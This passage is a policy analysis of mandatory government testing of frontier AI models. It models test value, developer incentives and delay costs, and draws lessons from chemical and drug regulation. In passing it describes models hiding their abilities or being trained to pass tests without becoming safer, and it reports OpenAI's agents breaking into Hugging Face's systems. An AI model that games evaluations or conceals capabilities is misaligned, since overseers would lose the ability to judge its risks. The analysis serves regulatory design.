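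An early test would probably be less accurate, since the model is unfinished and testers have had less time to learn how to use it, but it could still be worth more. Suppose a test before internal use could reach 90% of the harm, compared with 50% for the release test, with the same invented holding cost and false-positive rate. At a sensitivity of only 40%, the early test would be worth $90.5 million, compared with $64.5 million for the release test at 60%. The early test would be the better choice at any sensitivity above about 33%.

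That comparison leaves out some practical problems. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and testing each one would multiply both false alarms and costs, so a law would have to specify a few points for testing. Early tests also can't prevent theft, for which METR recommends better security, and they need strong containment to avoid repeating the Hugging Face break-in.

Enforcement would also be harder, because an agency may not know that an internal model exists, while a release is public. The law would have to require developers to report large training runs or admit evaluators who can see what is running. Such access is possible. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research can study selected models that OpenAI hasn't released. But OpenAI granted that access voluntarily, and the developers whose internal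 models most need inspection may be the least willing to do the same.

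## How would developers respond to a mandate?

In the invented case so far, the prior, the test's sensitivity and the developer's own testing were fixed. In practice, all three depend partly on developers, who would know that a test was coming and could prepare for it. The same law can encourage preparation that makes a model safer and preparation that only makes it look safer.

### Fixing dangers before the test

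Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the prospect of a test leads developers to find and fix half of the dangerous models in advance, so that the prior probability of a model being dangerous falls from 1% to 0.5%. Each early fix avoids $40 billion of harm and costs $1 billion. Averaged across all models, this prevention is worth 0.005 × $39 billion = $195 million. The test would then catch fewer dangerous models, so its value drops from $184.5 million to about $67 million. Prevention and the test are together worth about $262 million per model, before subtracting the costs of testing and delay.

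Someone who judged the mandate only by what its tests caught would miss about three quarters of that gain, and might conclude from the few catches that the mandate was failing. But the $262 million leaves out the cost of searching. Developers don't know in advance which models are dangerous, so they would have to look harder at all of them. If the extra search cost more than about $78 million per model, society would have been better off if developers had waited for the test.

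Mandatory testing doesn't automatically give developers a reason to fix dangerous models before submitting them. A developer might already know that its model is dangerous and that it would bear none of the harm. If it submits the model unfixed, it faces a 60% chance of an alarm and a $1 billion hold, an expected cost of $600 million. Fixing the model first costs $1 billion for certain, so submitting it unfixed is the less expensive choice. The developer would fix the model first only if doing so cost less than $600 million, or if the law added a fine of more than about $667 million for submitting a dangerous model. If the test caught only 30% of dangerous models, the fine would have to exceed about $2.3 billion. A weaker test therefore catches fewer dangerous models and also gives developers less reason to fix them before testing.

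*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether AI companies properly remove data from trained models. In the model, more inspection and higher fines both lead to stricter compliance, with diminishing returns. The auditor stops inspecting when it expects fines to bring in less than the audits cost. A government agency that reasoned this way could stop inspecting once most companies complied, and compliance could then fall.

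The invented case has the same problem. If developers fixed 80% of the dangerous models in advance, the prior probability of danger would be 0.2% and the prevention would be worth $312 million. But an alarm would then raise that probability to only 2.3%, below the break-even point of 2.5%, so a regulator who judged each model separately would allow its release. Developers who foresaw this would have no reason to fix anything. A law that required a hold after every alarm would lose about $3 million per model on the test, but it would preserve the $312 million benefit. Compulsory holds looked wasteful earlier because the calculation left out their effect on developers.

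A pass mark also gives developers no reason to exceed it. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose that the regulator reject models below a threshold, pair the others at random and reward the developer of the more compliant model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or a faster release. They prove that rational developers would then exceed the threshold. In their experiments, the design raised compliance by more than 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. However, the proof assumes that developer and regulator measure compliance on data from the same distribution, and that spending more on compliance makes a model more compliant. In practice, a developer could win the reward by raising its model's score without making the model less dangerous.

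### Tuning a model to the test

Developers can train a model on questions like those in the test. If this taught dangerous models to pass without making them safer, and halved the test's sensitivity to 30%, the hypothetical test would be worth $67.5 million instead of $184.5 million. The loss is the same as when a model hides its abilities. The training might also reduce false alarms. If the false-positive rate also halved, to 2.5%, the test would be worth about $92 million.

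Some training of this kind improves safety. A model that has learned to refuse the tested requests is safer wherever users make similar requests. The test results mislead people only to the extent that the improvement is limited to what the test covers.

The best-known example of how large the effect can be is car emissions testing. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official test had a sensitivity of roughly zero for those cars, and researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring them on the road. The case shows that a large company with a lot to lose may still cheat, but it can't show how common such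 cheating is, because successful cheats stay hidden.

A frontier developer could get a milder version of the same result without meaning to deceive anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to work towards it instead of the outcome it stands for (Goodhart's law). They recommend keeping an audit's goals constant while changing its methods. They also want an oversight body that can withdraw auditors' credentials, since auditors have their own reasons to settle for an easy checklist.

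Keeping the test questions secret seems an obvious defence. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, explored this in a simulated market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of consumers. Language models made the strategic decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in one set of runs, and fixed rules made them in another. Dave and colleagues compared each benchmark's published scores with how well the same AI systems served the consumers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched.

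When the evaluator switched from public to private questions, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three. One of these tested clinical reasoning. Its private version weighted knowledge less and general reasoning more, and developers had already improved general reasoning because other benchmarks rewarded it. Scores rose although the systems were no more useful to the people the benchmark was supposed to represent.

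The simulation shows that a secret test can go wrong even if nobody leaks the questions, because the secret version may measure something slightly different. It can't show how much sensitivity secrecy would preserve in a test for weapons or cyberattack capabilities, because Dave and colleagues chose the abilities each benchmark rewards and measured customer satisfaction rather than danger. They write that their simulation doesn't predict any real market, and that it is unclear whether the mechanism would operate if approval came from a government gatekeeper.

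### Choosing which evidence to show

A developer can mislead a regulator without falsifying any results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate but must report everything the investigation finds. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

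The prosecutor can gain from this because the judge acquits by default. At the invented 1% prior, the regulator's default is to release, so a developer that wants to release its model has nothing to gain from an informative test. It would prefer no test, or one that never raises an alarm. At a prior of 5%, the regulator would hold the model by default, and the developer has a reason to design a test. Its best design passes every safe model and just enough dangerous ones to leave the probability of danger after a clean result at exactly 2.5%. Applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to the invented numbers gives the last row of this table:

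| Test, at a 5% prior | Dangerous models caught | Safe models passed | All models released | Value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 100% | 100% | 95% | $950 million |
| The invented test | 60% | 95% | 92.25% | $122.5 million |
| The developer's best design | 51.3% | 100% | 97.4% | $0 |

The developer's test never raises a false alarm and catches just over half of the dangerous models, but the harm from the dangerous models that pass exactly cancels the gain from releasing the safe ones. The developer gets only 2.4 percentage points more releases than it would with a perfect test, while the regulator loses the entire $950 million. No real developer could adjust a test so precisely. Still, a mandate that checks whether developers report their results truthfully, but lets them choose the test, may be worth very little.

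Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that nobody can hide a result after seeing it. If a developer could privately run three versions of the invented test, each with independent errors, and submit only the cleanest result, the regulator would see an alarm only if all three raised one. The sensitivity would fall to 21.6%, and at the original 1% prior the test would be worth about $84 million. If the regulator saw all three results and held the model after two or more alarms, together they would be worth about $246 million. In an experiment described in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate sample selection, although those playing evaluators did not behave as the theory predicted. A duty to report every run, including abandoned ones, would protect much of a test's value at little cost.

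In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) add the cost of research and the passage of time. A company pays for research step by step, and everyone sees the results. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the approver gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The company can give up at any point, and the other possible outcomes depend on the approver's powers.

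If the company can request approval only once, it stops its research as soon as the evidence is good enough to get it. In the invented case, it would stop when the probability of danger fell to 2.5%. As research costs and impatience approach zero, the company does as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who could pick any investigation.

If the approver can keep demanding more research, the standard for approval rises, but the company also gives up sooner after bad news because approval is further away. An approver that can commit to a standard in advance does best to choose a more lenient one than it would insist on case by case, because the lenient standard encourages the company to keep researching. Both sides prefer this fixed standard to open-ended demands. The NSA's review under the American AI Security Act would fall between the two, because the NSA could set its recommendations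 case by case but would have at most 60 days.

Who should have the power depends on the cost of research and how much delay matters. When research is free and nobody minds waiting, a committed approver always reaches the right decision, whereas company control lets through too many harmful products. With high enough costs or enough impatience, this ranking largely reverses, because the approver ignores the company's profits and research costs and sets too high a standard for approval. For frontier models, the computing cost of a test is tiny compared with the stakes, so an argument for leaving control with developers would have to rest mainly on delay. It would also have to account for the developer's share of the harm. The company in the basic model loses nothing when a bad product does damage, and Henry and Ottaviani note that liability or loss of reputation would change its payoffs.

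### Relying on someone else's test

A developer that expects a government test may decide that its own is no longer worth running. In the earlier calculation, adding a government test with the same error rates as the developer's was worth about $47 million. If the developer drops its own test, the government's test only replaces it, and the mandate adds nothing. If that replacement has a sensitivity of only 40%, with the same false-positive rate, the country is $78 million per model worse off than before the law. A mandate can prevent this by requiring developers to keep testing and to hand over their results, but checking that a company ran a test is much easier than checking that it tried hard.

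Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, prove something similar about two companies that build a product in turn. An upstream developer makes a general-purpose model and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and may raise its safety to β₁. Revenue is r times the final level of safety, the upstream developer receives a share δ of it, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

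upstream profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

In the paper's simplest example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, which reaches 0.5. If a law then requires the specialist, but not the upstream developer, to reach 0.49, the upstream developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference and still earns a very small profit. The upstream developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and the product ends up slightly less safe than without the law. With the same equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and one just above 0.375 would reduce safety by a quarter.

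Whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire. A floor backfires only if it is below the level of safety the companies would reach without regulation and the upstream developer makes more money by leaving the work to the specialist. Floors on both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits, because each would be willing to spend more if it could be sure that the other would too.

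This is a poor argument against a testing mandate for frontier developers, which would cover the upstream company, but a better one against a law that tests only finished applications. The proof also makes the strong assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator measures without error and that a safer product always earns more. Laufer and colleagues also found that the floor could backfire in numerical examples with two attributes, safety and performance, again when it was weak and fell mainly on the specialist.

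### Moving outside the mandate

A developer can avoid a release test by using the model only internally, where it can still do harm. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models before release, lists such unsanctioned use among its five main challenges. The proposed process resembles how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to start a training run above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and issue a card that sets the conditions for legal use.

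Requirements that start before training leave developers fewer ways to avoid testing, but a computing threshold adds one, because a developer can keep a training run just below it. Even a few evasions could greatly reduce the mandate's value if the riskiest models are the ones that avoid testing. Suppose 10% of models in the invented case avoid the test. If they are a random tenth, the mandate's value falls by a tenth, to about $166 million per model. If they include half of the dangerous models, it falls to about $72 million.

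*Certified Safe* proposes a design for an approval system, so it can show what such a system would need but not how developers would behave under it. As evidence that approval works, it cites American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contributed to that record. The count excludes the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified that aircraft, and the US Justice Department later charged Boeing with deceiving the agency about its flight-control software. Even an experienced regulator that can refuse approval can depend on what the manufacturer chooses to tell it.

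### What rivals learn

Test results can also change what other developers do. A developer that has fallen behind may cut its safety work to catch up if results show that a competitor's model is unexpectedly capable. It may instead slow down and check its own models if results reveal a dangerous flaw in a widely used training method. Publishing details of the flaw without the capability scores would therefore encourage caution more than publishing the scores alone.

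Both effects are speculative, but they could be large. In the invented case, with the test in place, each percentage point added to a rival's prior costs about $166 million per model. If one developer's result made a rival careless enough to raise its prior from 1% to about 2.1%, the extra expected loss from the rival's next model would cancel the $184.5 million value of the first developer's test.

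## What does delay cost?

In the invented case, the test is worth $184.5 million per model, not counting the costs of running it and delaying release. Running the test is fairly cheap, but the delay can cost more than the test is worth because users and cyber defenders have to wait for a better model.

### Evaluators, computing and staff

A House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If CAISI spent all of that on testing ten frontier models a year, the government would spend $10 million per model. This is a rough ceiling, and the true figure would be lower because the draft also has CAISI write guidelines and standards.

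Computing is a small part of the cost. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites UK AISI's estimates for a simulated network attack in which the model may use 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, one attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred attempts with either Claude model would cost about $8,500.

The developer also has to assign staff to help the evaluators. If 20 people who each cost $1 million a year did nothing else for a month (invented figures), the developer would spend about $1.7 million.

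### Why lost revenue is a poor measure

A developer that has to delay a release by a month can estimate the sales it will lose. The loss to society can be much larger, because people often value AI at far more than they pay for it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money, drawn at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the March 2026 answers, the researchers estimated that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, this gives a consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year. By comparison, the researchers put the 2025 worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at $14.2 billion.

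An earlier estimate for 2024 showed a similar gap, with $97 billion of consumer surplus against about $7 billion of US revenue, according to an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Collis calculates from those figures that consumers received about 93% of the gains. Their share may be even higher, because the calculation counts all revenue as the companies' gain, much of which covers costs.

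Lost revenue can also greatly overstate the cost of delay. Suppose a customer values the delayed model at $30 a month and would pay $20 for it, but can instead pay a rival $20 for a model they value at $28. The delay transfers $20 a month from the developer to the rival. If the two models cost the same to run, society loses only the $2 difference in value, a tenth of the developer's lost revenue.

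Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that AI tools are close substitutes. People who used several did not value AI significantly more than those who used one, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A test that delayed only one developer might therefore cost society very little, but a mandate that delayed every developer would cost more, because nobody could switch to an equally new model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that companies that depend on frontier models could get new capabilities later.

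### The yearly loss is the lag times the growth

While testing delays a new model's release, people keep using the old models and go without the improvement.

Let B(t) be the yearly rate at which people benefit from AI at time t. If every model arrives L years late, people at time t have the benefits they would otherwise have had at time t − L. If benefits grow steadily by G dollars a year, then:

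loss in one year = ∫ [B(t) − B(t − L)] dt = L × G

Suppose annual benefits grow by $50 billion each year, which is another invented number. A 30-day lag then costs about $4.1 billion a year (30/365 of $50 billion), or $411 million per model if developers release ten a year. Calculating the loss for a single model gives the same answer, because each model adds $5 billion a year in benefits and users wait 30 days for it.

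Applying the lag to total benefits of $150 billion would give $12.3 billion, three times as much. That figure would be right only if people lost all access to AI for 30 days every year. The lag is also permanent but doesn't accumulate, so after ten years of the mandate, each model still arrives 30 days late.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* continues the surveys and estimates that consumer surplus rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026. With that growth of $67 billion a year in the formula, a 30-day lag would cost about $5.5 billion a year.

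These estimates depend heavily on a minority of users. The median user in March 2026 wanted only about $11 to give up AI for a month. About 12% of people refused even $500, and they account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. *What AI Is Actually Worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, points out that using the median would reduce the total from $172 billion to $16 billion. The total is the mean times the number of users, so the median can't replace the mean, but the post is right that a few very high valuations make the estimate fragile.

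After several corrections, stevenc81 prefers an estimate of about $25 billion a year. If that total had also grown by 58% in a year, as the Stanford estimate did, the 30-day lag would cost only about $75 million per model. One correction excludes the value of work use because it belongs in business accounts, but it would still be a loss to society if a delay took it away.

The survey figures may be too low, because the researchers counted no valuation above $500 and left out companies' profits and any effect on the pace of science. People may also want more than 12 times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year. But nobody in the surveys had to give anything up, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones.

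### How much of the growth comes from new models

The formula assumes that new models cause all of the growth, but some of it comes from more people using existing models, and a testing mandate wouldn't delay that.

Between July 2025 and March 2026, consumer surplus rose by $56 billion. Applying the Stanford lab's method to the published figures attributes about $31 billion of that to a higher average value per user, $20 billion to new users and $5 billion to the two together. From March to July 2026, the number of users grew but the average value fell slightly, even though several new frontier models came out. This suggests that crediting all growth to new models overstates their contribution. The new models may still have been valuable to consumers, because people who start using AI late may value it less and pull down the average.

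The table shows how much of the hypothetical test's $184.5 million value remains after subtracting the cost of delay, but before subtracting the cost of evaluators and staff. It uses the $50 billion of growth and ten models a year, and compares the results under two assumptions about how much of that growth new models cause.

| Delay added to every model | New models cause all growth | New models cause a quarter |
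|---|---|---|
| None | +$184.5 million | +$184.5 million |
| 7 days | +$89 million | +$161 million |
| 30 days | −$226 million | +$82 million |
| 60 days | −$637 million | −$21 million |

If new models cause all the growth, the test breaks even at about 13 days of delay. A perfect test, worth $390 million, would break even at about 28 days, so no test would justify a 30-day delay, even with a possible harm of $40 billion. This conclusion is based on invented numbers, and a higher prior or larger harm could reverse it.

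Under the same assumption, each day of delay costs $13.7 million per model, more than the $10 million that CAISI would spend on each review if ten reviews a year used its whole budget. Doubling the evaluators' budget would therefore save more than it cost if it shortened each review by one day. An extra day of testing is worth the delay only if it raises sensitivity by about 3.5 percentage points or more, since each point is worth $3.9 million.

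### When 30 days is no delay, or far more than 30

A review delays a model only if the model would otherwise have been ready sooner. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that plans ahead can run its own tests and train its filters during that time. If this work takes 30 days, the review adds no delay. If it takes eight days, a 30-day review adds 22 days, or $301 million per model, assuming new models cause all the growth.

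If the developer changes the model during the review, however, evaluators may need to repeat part of the test on the final version.

The number of reviews an agency can carry out at once can also matter more than the review period written into a law or order. Suppose one team reviews one model at a time, each review takes 30 days, and ten models a year arrive at random. The team would be busy 82% of the time. By queueing theory, the average model would wait about 69 days for its review to start, for a total delay of 99 days. With a second team, the average wait would fall to about three days. Real releases may cluster because developers respond to each other, which would make the waits longer.

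A deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act prevents such queues, but some reviews may end without a result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if a proposed mandatory CAISI evaluation had a similar deadline, the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

The length of the deadline is also a political choice. An earlier draft of the June 2026 executive order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In the invented case, a full 90-day delay would cost $1.2 billion per model, and the American AI Security Act's review would cost up to $822 million with its extension. A substantially modified model would need another review under the Act.

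A Senate bill reproduced by Congress.wiki would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system until they met the bill's requirements, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. If the fine stayed at that minimum, a developer with daily sales above $1 million might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to wait.

An analyst should count the delay from testing separately from the delay after an alarm. Every model has to wait for its test, but only about one in 18 would trigger an alarm in the invented case, and the $1 billion cost of holding a model already includes the wait while the developer fixes it. Any delay from the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders belongs in the holding cost. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for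 90 days at a time. If the provisional period and one 90-day period ran in full, users would wait 135 days. At $13.7 million a day, that wait alone would raise the holding cost to about $1.85 billion and cut the test's value from $184.5 million to $137 million.

### Defenders who have to wait

A model that finds security flaws helps defenders repair them, so delaying its release can leave systems vulnerable for longer. For a model with strong cyber capabilities, this loss could be much larger than the loss of the convenience and enjoyment that consumers report in surveys.

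After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. The obstacle here was filters rather than a testing period, but a defender who can't use a model gets no protection from it in either case.

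A mandate could let selected defenders use a model during the review. The Commerce Department did something similar on 26 June, when it let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again while the company's Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The executive order's voluntary framework, by contrast, can delay defenders along with everyone else, because the government's 30 days come before trusted partners get access, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

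### Who Does Withholding Delay?

The full model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares how a restriction delays different groups of people. Sophisticated attackers may steal a restricted AI model, copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, or use a comparable foreign one. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually has fewer ways around the restriction. The paper's model also includes opportunistic attackers, who become a threat mainly when access is easy.

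Each group finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time. If λ is that rate and ρ is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years, then under a permanent restriction:

share of discounted time with access = λ ÷ (λ + ρ)

Under the baseline assumptions, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. With a discount rate of 0.35, attackers have access for 73% of the discounted time and defenders for 67%. Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

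That doesn't make release the better policy. The paper compares permanently controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few safeguards. It calculates welfare as the benefits of access minus the harm from both kinds of attacker, and for open weights it also subtracts a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the copies.

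In the baseline, early access for defenders has a welfare score of −1.067, slightly better than the −1.112 for safeguarded open weights. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The best period of early access is 1.72 years, but this is close to the model's two-year maximum, and the paper warns against treating it as a recommendation.

The ranking of policies changes easily with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded open weights rank first in 43.6% of cases, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is best. The share for controlled access falls to 7.7% when the ranges of assumptions are narrower and rises to 32.3% when they are wider.

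The model is more useful for a testing mandate when applied to one month. Defenders gain a head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the early access in years:

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

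In the baseline, defenders need almost five months on average to make repairs. Giving them the model during a 30-day review would therefore produce a head start only 18% of the time, and a 60-day review would do so 31% of the time. Early access is better than none, but a month is probably too short for most repairs.

All these rates are assumptions. The paper lists both groups' real times to a substitute among the quantities nobody has measured. It also includes no test, so it can help estimate what is lost by waiting for a test result, but not what the result is worth.

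### Ground lost to foreign and open models

UK AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal evaluations from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the newer gap.

As with users' benefits, a fixed 30-day delay shortens American developers' lead over foreign rivals once, not every year. The lead may shrink by less than 30 days, because developers can keep working on their next models during the review, and rivals that learn from released American models would also have to wait. But if customers switch to a foreign model during the delay and stay with it, the American developer could lose more than a month of sales.

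Users lose less from a delay because they can use foreign models while they wait. But an analyst who assumes these models are close substitutes when estimating that loss has to assume the same when estimating how much harm the delay prevents.

### Learning from a staged release

A developer can also learn about a model by releasing it slowly, first to a small group and then to more people. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024) and Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) treat the speed of adoption as a choice for society when people are still learning about the harms. Both are cited in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026).

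How much delay helps depends on how a model's dangers can be discovered. If researchers can find a danger through testing, delaying release may prevent harm. If the danger appears only in real use, delay won't reveal it, but an early release to a limited group may do so while the problem is still small.

Regulators may not know in advance which of these is true, and developers who know more may have little reason to tell them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) finds that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation does best under the least favourable learning process. It compares this policy to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a new product under limits set by the regulator. A cap on the number of early users would apply the same idea to a frontier model.

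Real use provides far more data than a test. Suppose 10,000 early users each send 20 prompts a day for 30 days. If none of the six million answers is harmful, the rule of three puts the harm rate below about one in two million, compared with one in 174 for a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. This bound holds only if the developer notices every harmful answer and the early users resemble later ones. If the early users are vetted companies, they are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon, so their use provides little evidence about that danger.

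The early users may also suffer the harm that the developer is trying to learn about. In the invented case, suppose that a developer gives 20% of users access for 30 days while the others wait, and that the $40 billion of harm would build up evenly over a year in proportion to use. A dangerous model would do about $660 million of harm during the trial. With a 1% prior probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is $6.6 million, while giving those users the model a month early saves about $82 million in delay costs. The trial looks worthwhile if the harm grows with use, as it might with bad advice. If a single early user could cause the whole $40 billion of harm, the expected loss could be as high as $400 million.

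A staged release is safest while the developer can still withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing the weights. After announcing the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI had 264 days to learn before it published the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 only 11 days after first offering the model online.

A mandate could require a short test before a developer offers a model online and a longer review before it publishes the weights. Most users would have online access to the model during the longer review, so the delay would mainly affect people who need to run or modify it themselves.

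## What do chemical testing and drug approval show?

Regulators of chemicals and drugs have had to weigh accuracy against delay for decades, and economists have tried to quantify that trade-off in both fields.

### Testing chemicals for cancer risk

To test whether a chemical causes cancer, toxicologists traditionally give rats or mice near-toxic doses for about two years and count the tumours. In *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*, Omenn and Lave (1986) wrote that most of the chemicals people encounter had never been properly tested, and that laboratory tests without live animals had become accurate enough to screen them.

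Lave and colleagues (1988) then asked whether the rodent test was worth running. They used the same four outcomes as the invented AI case: a chemical either causes cancer in people or doesn't, and the test is either positive or negative. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) report in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* that the test was not worth its cost for most chemicals.

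One reason may be that results in one rodent species only modestly predict results in another. Gold, Manley and Ames found in 1992 that about 75% of the chemicals that were positive in one rodent species were also positive in a second. Chance alone would give about 50%, because half of the chemicals were positive in each species. If one species is treated as a test for the other, these figures imply a sensitivity of 75%, a false-positive rate of 25% and a likelihood ratio of only 3. Predicting human cancers at much lower doses is presumably harder.

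In the invented AI case, a test with these error rates would be worth $45 million per model before costs, and it could change the decision only for priors between about 0.8% and 7.1%. A chemical that already looks fairly safe or fairly dangerous would probably fall outside the equivalent range, so testing it would not change the decision.

### Why a quick, rough test can be worth more

Hagiwara and colleagues consider a hypothetical chemical to which 350 million people are already exposed. A fast test costs $5,000 and takes one year, while a slow test costs $5 million and takes five years. Before testing, the plausible values for the chemical's toxicity span a factor of 10 million. The fast test narrows this to a factor of 10,000 and the slow test to a factor of 100. After either test, the regulator needs two more years to bring in controls.

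The researchers add up the costs over 20 years, with each death valued at $8.8 million and controls costing up to $2.2 billion a year. They then extend the usual calculation by one term:

value of a delayed result = value of the same result if it came at once − cost of delay

The table gives their results for a regulator that balances the cost of controls against the deaths they prevent. In the second pair of rows, the regulator knows more about the chemical at the start.

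| Initial range of toxicity | Test | Value if immediate | Cost of delay | Value after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 million | Fast | $9.8 billion | $2.9 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Factor of 10 million | Slow | $11.3 billion | $13.5 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| Factor of 100,000 | Fast | $744 million | $98 million | $646 million |
| Factor of 100,000 | Slow | $1,384 million | $683 million | $701 million |

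With the wider range, the slow test would be worth 15% more than the fast one if both results came immediately. But the regulator would cut exposure by 73% without any test, and waiting for a result postpones that protection. Even perfect information would be worth about −$2 billion if it took five years to arrive. With the narrower range, the regulator would cut exposure by only 24% without a test, so waiting postpones much less protection and the slow test is worth slightly more than the fast one.

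The negative values depend on the assumption that the regulator does nothing while the test runs. A regulator that could cut exposure immediately, and revise the cut at no cost when the result came, would never be worse off for having the result. Restricting an AI model's release during a long test would work similarly.

Hagiwara and colleagues also model a regulator that acts only when it is 95% sure that the risk exceeds a fixed limit. If the initial range spans a factor of 100,000, the fast test gives this regulator enough evidence to act in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 9.6% for the slow test. The fast test is worth $168 million and the slow one $1.4 billion, even after accounting for its delay. A rough test is worth little if the law requires more certainty than the test can provide. Quick AI tests could likewise provide too little certainty for the judge in Anthropic's draft bill.

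In this example, the fast test still has the higher return per dollar because it costs a thousandth as much. Return per dollar is a sensible measure for an agency with a fixed budget and an inventory of more than 86,000 chemicals, most of which lack detailed toxicity data. It would be a poor guide for frontier AI, where there might be ten models a year and the test costs little compared with the possible harm. An AI regulator should instead compare the total net benefit of each test.

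A companion study, *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, also found that shortening a test helped more than reducing its uncertainty. It measures the ratio of the cost of testing to the chance of a correct decision, so lower is better. Across 5,000 chemicals, under a simple decision rule, a shorter test reduced the average ratio from 15 to 1.1, while a fivefold reduction in uncertainty reduced it only to 14. Under a more complex rule, reducing uncertainty helped more, lowering the ratio from 23 to 14, but the shorter test lowered it to 1.6.

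### EPA's five-day test

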